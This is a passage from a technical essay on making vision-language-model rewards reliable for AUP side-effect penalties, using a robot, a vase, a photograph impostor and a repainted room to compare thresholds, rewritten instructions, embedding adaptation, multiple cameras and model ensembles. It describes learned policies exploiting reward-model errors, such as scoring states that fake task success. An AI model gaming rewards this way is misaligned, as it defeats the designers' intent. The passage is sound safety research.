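| Raw similarity | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.295 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.265 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.295 excludes the photograph and restores the full penalty for smashing the vase. But it also counts the repainted room as a total loss, so once the wall is green, the robot can smash the vase without penalty. (This zero penalty is actually 0 divided by 0 if there is only one goal; if there are others, the vase adds nothing to the sum.) Lowering the threshold to 0.265 corrects the result for the repainted room but includes the photograph again.

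No threshold can fix both, because the photograph scores higher than the real vase in front of the green wall. Calibrating on pictures of the painted room would only lower the threshold to below 0.27.

With twenty goals about the room, the strict threshold can be worse than no threshold. If painting drops all twenty sentences below the threshold, the penalty is 1 for painting and 0.05 for smashing the vase. If painting earns 1 point, the weight $\lambda$ has to stay below 1 for painting to be worthwhile, so the robot loses at most 0.05 points for smashing the vase. With raw similarities, the limit was 0.13 points.

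### A stricter "yes"

A similar threshold can be set on the probability that a generative model assigns to an answer. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on attempts generated by a video model, using only those that a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL judged successful.

When the model answered yes or no on 40 attempts that people had labeled, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures and missed 7 of the 22 successes. Guo and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced the false positives. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 87% of attempts on average, up from 46%. Training on real successes alone reached 75%. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

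The stricter threshold can't recover any of the seven missed successes and may add to them. This did little harm to the robot arm, because the system generated 500 imagined attempts per task in each round and could discard some good ones and still have enough. A household has only one vase, though, so if the threshold rejects good evidence that the vase is whole, there is no other evidence to replace it.

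Suppose the model gives "the vase is standing on the table" a probability of 0.95 for the real vase, 0.7 for the photograph, 0.6 for the vase in front of the green wall and 0.05 for the pieces. With a yes-or-no answer, the photograph counts as a standing vase. With a threshold of 0.8 it no longer does, but neither does the real vase in the painted room, which is the same problem the similarity threshold had. A stricter "yes" carries over only if the intact vase still gets a higher probability than any fake, such as the photograph, after every ordinary change to the room.

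### Rewriting the instruction

A better description of the goal can change the order of the scores. Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward to find better descriptions automatically, after a robot arm trained on a vision-language model's judgments earned more and more reward without ever putting a nut on a peg. On clips from correct demonstrations of that task, the model had wrongly reported success in only 5.3% of the unfinished clips, but it had also recognized only 0.6% of the finished ones, so nearly all the rewards the arm could find came from the model's mistakes.

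Demo2Reward starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and cuts each into clips that end at every possible step. A person or the simulator labels whether the task is complete at the end of each clip. A second model reads the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the scoring mistakes, and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it has a higher value of

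$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it recognizes. After 100 rounds, the program fixes the instruction and the robot starts learning.

| Task | False positives, before and after | Recognized successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
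| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The new instructions removed every false positive on the demonstrations and raised success rates in simulation by up to 40%. With them, a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written reward. Rewards from Lee and colleagues' specially trained grader produced no consistent success in the same simulated tasks, perhaps because that grader had learned from videos of real robots.

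A weight of 0.01 on recognized successes is a poor choice for an auxiliary goal. An instruction that always answers "no" gets a value of 1, the same as one that recognizes every success but wrongly accepts 1% of the unfinished clips (0.99 + 0.01). Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers after reaching an instruction that always answers "no", so they ran it ten times per task and kept the best result. A designer using the method for AUP could instead require an instruction to recognize a minimum share of successes under every wall color and kind of light the room is likely to have.

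Recognized successes for the square nut fell to 6.7%, but that may still be enough for AUP. The goal keeps its value if the robot can find a nut position that the model recognizes and leave the nut there, but not if recognition depends on something the robot can't control, such as daylight.

The demonstrations also lack the kinds of failure that matter for AUP. Every negative example shows a task the robot has not finished yet, and none shows a snapped peg or a photograph of a finished assembly. A false positive rate of zero on these clips therefore puts no limit on $m$. For the vase, the labeled examples would have to include the broken vase, the photograph and the intact vase in the repainted room. An instruction such as "a solid vase stands on the table; ignore the color of the wall, and do not count pictures of vases" could then give the real vase the highest score in both rooms.

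Someone still has to think of the photograph before it can be used as a negative example. One way to find such impostors would be to break the vase in a simulator, train a policy to maximize the score from there, and have a person label the state the policy reaches. Each impostor would then become a new negative example. Gumbsch and colleagues did not run this kind of search. It could find the photograph only if the simulator's designer had included one.

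The rewritten instructions can also depart from the goal. One calls a blue stick red, which Gumbsch and colleagues think better matches how the model perceives the scene. Another counts a mug as in place only if there is a green dot near the coffee machine's spout. An auxiliary goal worded this way would penalize the robot for covering the dot and would be harder for a person to check. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method may fit a few demonstrations too closely and fail when the scene looks different, as it would after painting.

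### Adapting the embedding

Before most researchers moved to generative models, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, repaired the similarity score itself. They left the vision-language model unchanged and added a small trainable network after each of its two encoders. Training adjusted these networks so that an image $o^+$ from a successful attempt scored higher than an image $o^-$ from a failed one, by at least a margin $\delta$:

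$$\max\left(0,\ r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\right)$$

The same loss ranked later images of a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the robot's first success, the method ranked images by their similarity to a picture of the finished task. An ordinary agent without the text score took turns controlling the robot, to help when it got stuck.

The dead ends were states that scored well even though the task wasn't done. In one test with only the unadapted score, the arm was supposed to open a door, but it moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. If "the door is open" were an auxiliary goal with this score, jamming the door shut would hardly change the goal's attainable value, because the arm could still move to that position.

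On ten simulated tasks, robots trained on the true task reward alone succeeded 37% of the time on average. Adding the unadapted score lowered this to 28%. Taking turns with the ordinary agent raised it to 54%, and adapting the embedding as well raised it to 76%, or 70% without the picture of the finished task. None of the methods ever solved the two tasks that required grasping an object and then moving it.

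Adaptation can pass the test that a threshold fails, because it can make the vase in the painted room score higher than the photograph. The margin $\delta$ determines how far apart the two scores move. With a $\delta$ of 0.01, a vase at 0.30 and a photograph at 0.29 already satisfy the loss, so training would leave the penalty for smashing the vase at 0.03. Fu and colleagues point out that their loss corrects the ranking of the scores rather than their absolute values. A correct ranking is enough to guide a robot toward a task, but AUP depends on the size of the gap between scores.

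Getting the labels is a bigger obstacle. Fu and colleagues took their labels from the true task reward, but an auxiliary goal with a true reward wouldn't need a text score. A designer would have to label pictures by hand or get the labels from a simulator, then use them to adapt the embedding before freezing it.

### Several cameras

Additional cameras mainly help with errors of perspective. If a gripper hovers between one camera and its target, a view from the side shows that it is in the wrong place. Suppose four cameras watch the table, and after smashing the vase the robot can hold a picture of the intact vase in front of one of them. That camera's score is 0.30 and the other three each score 0.22, for an average of 0.24. The normalized penalty is then 0.20, whereas it would be zero if the blocked camera were the only one. Using the lowest of the four scores instead of the average would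 raise the penalty to its full value of 0.27.

But the lowest score also depends on the worst view of the intact vase. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, filmed simulated robots from four sides and found that the same behavior scores differently from different angles, often higher from the front. If the intact vase scores only 0.24 from behind, the lowest score falls from 0.24 to 0.22 when the vase breaks, and the penalty is 0.08. Rescaling each camera's scores separately would reduce this problem.

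Luo and colleagues addressed this by training a function of the robot's state, such as its joint angles, to match the rankings of behavior based on videos from all four sides. They report better results than two earlier methods on simulated tasks, where the robots also received the true task reward. For a side-effect penalty, the state would have to include the condition of the vase, which a robot's joint angles don't reveal.

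More views don't help with the painted room, because all the cameras see the same green wall. Extra views also help only if the model uses them, and Gemma 4 failed to use the three views of the grapes in FailBench. Scoring each view separately would at least keep the answer from depending on one misleading image.

### Several models and several wordings

The method of combining models matters as much as the choice of models. The table shows two cases, each with three models that score every state 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first, the robot causes a flood, and one model ignores the "no" in "there is no water on the floor". In the second, the robot smashes the vase, and the photograph causes two of the three models to give the wrong score. The correct change in attainable value is 100 in both cases.

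| How to combine the scores | Flood, one model ignores the "no" | Smashed vase, photograph fools two models |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest score | 0 | 100 |
| Use the majority's answer | 100 | 0 |
| Treat each model's score as a separate auxiliary goal | 67 | 33 |

Taking the lowest score is good at excluding impostors, but a single misreading can erase the goal. The model that ignores the "no" gives a dry floor 0 and the other two give a wet floor 0, so the combined score is 0 everywhere. Using separate goals always preserves some, but not all, of the penalty in these examples, because AUP averages the changes rather than the scores.

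All three methods work less well when the models make the same mistakes. If each of three models wrongly accepts one state in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that all three wrongly accept the same state among 1,000 reachable states is about one in a million. If all three models share a tenth of those mistakes, the chance rises to about 10%, or 39% with 5,000 reachable states.

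Vision-language models often make the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and estimated that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, related models outvoted the best model even though it was right. Voting within each family first, and then between families, recovered 18 to 26 percentage points of accuracy on those questions. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples that a majority vote can't correct, because three separately trained models all gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, without using the relevant part of the image.

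Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of dissimilar language models gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote on all ten benchmarks than equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. If a program scored those cases as zero, it would miss some true auxiliary goals. These studies measured answers to questions, so they don't show how often a trained policy would find a state that causes every model to err.

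Paraphrasing a goal takes fewer resources than adding a model, and it can fix problems that come from the wording. For example, a model may ignore the negation in "there is no water on the floor", so adding the goal "the floor is dry" would preserve at least part of the penalty for a flood. Paraphrasing would help little with the photograph, which matches "an intact vase is on the table" about as well as it matches "the vase is standing on the table".

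Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments show why a designer should read automatically generated wordings before using them. They repeated their search for two tasks and trained a separate robot on each resulting instruction. Success rates were similar, but two of the three instructions for closing a box with its cover required the box to be off the table, which was not part of the task. The model may have misidentified the cover as the box. An auxiliary goal of lifting the box, taken literally, would lose no attainable value if the robot broke the cover. Because each robot learned from only one instruction, the experiments don't test combining several wordings in one reward.

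### Random goals beside named ones

Random or learned goals cover harms that nobody thought to name. They could also add some penalty for smashing the vase when CLIP would match the sentence about it to something else, such as a photograph of the vase. The photograph may get a very different score from the real vase under a random goal.

Whether random goals help depends on which encoder they are built from. If the designer builds them from CLIP's image embeddings, and CLIP gives the photograph and the vase nearly the same embedding, any smooth function of the embedding will give them nearly the same score. The photograph would then be an impostor for the random goals as well as for the named goal. An encoder trained separately on pictures of the room, like the one in SafeLife, would miss different distinctions. But it would still register the green wall as a change, so random goals can't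 remove the false penalty for painting.

Random goals also dilute the named ones. Adding twenty of them to a list of twenty sentences would halve the normalized penalty for smashing the vase, from 0.05 to 0.025, if all forty goals have equal attainable values and the random ones don't depend on the vase. A designer could avoid this by averaging the two groups separately:

$$\lambda_{\text{named}}\,P_{\text{named}} + \lambda_{\text{random}}\,P_{\text{random}}$$

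where each $P$ is the average penalty within one group. The random group's weight would have to be small enough that its false alarms don't stop the robot from working, but large enough to make the robot avoid harms that no sentence mentions. Turner and colleagues' experiments can't settle that weight, because their random and learned goals never appeared together with named ones.
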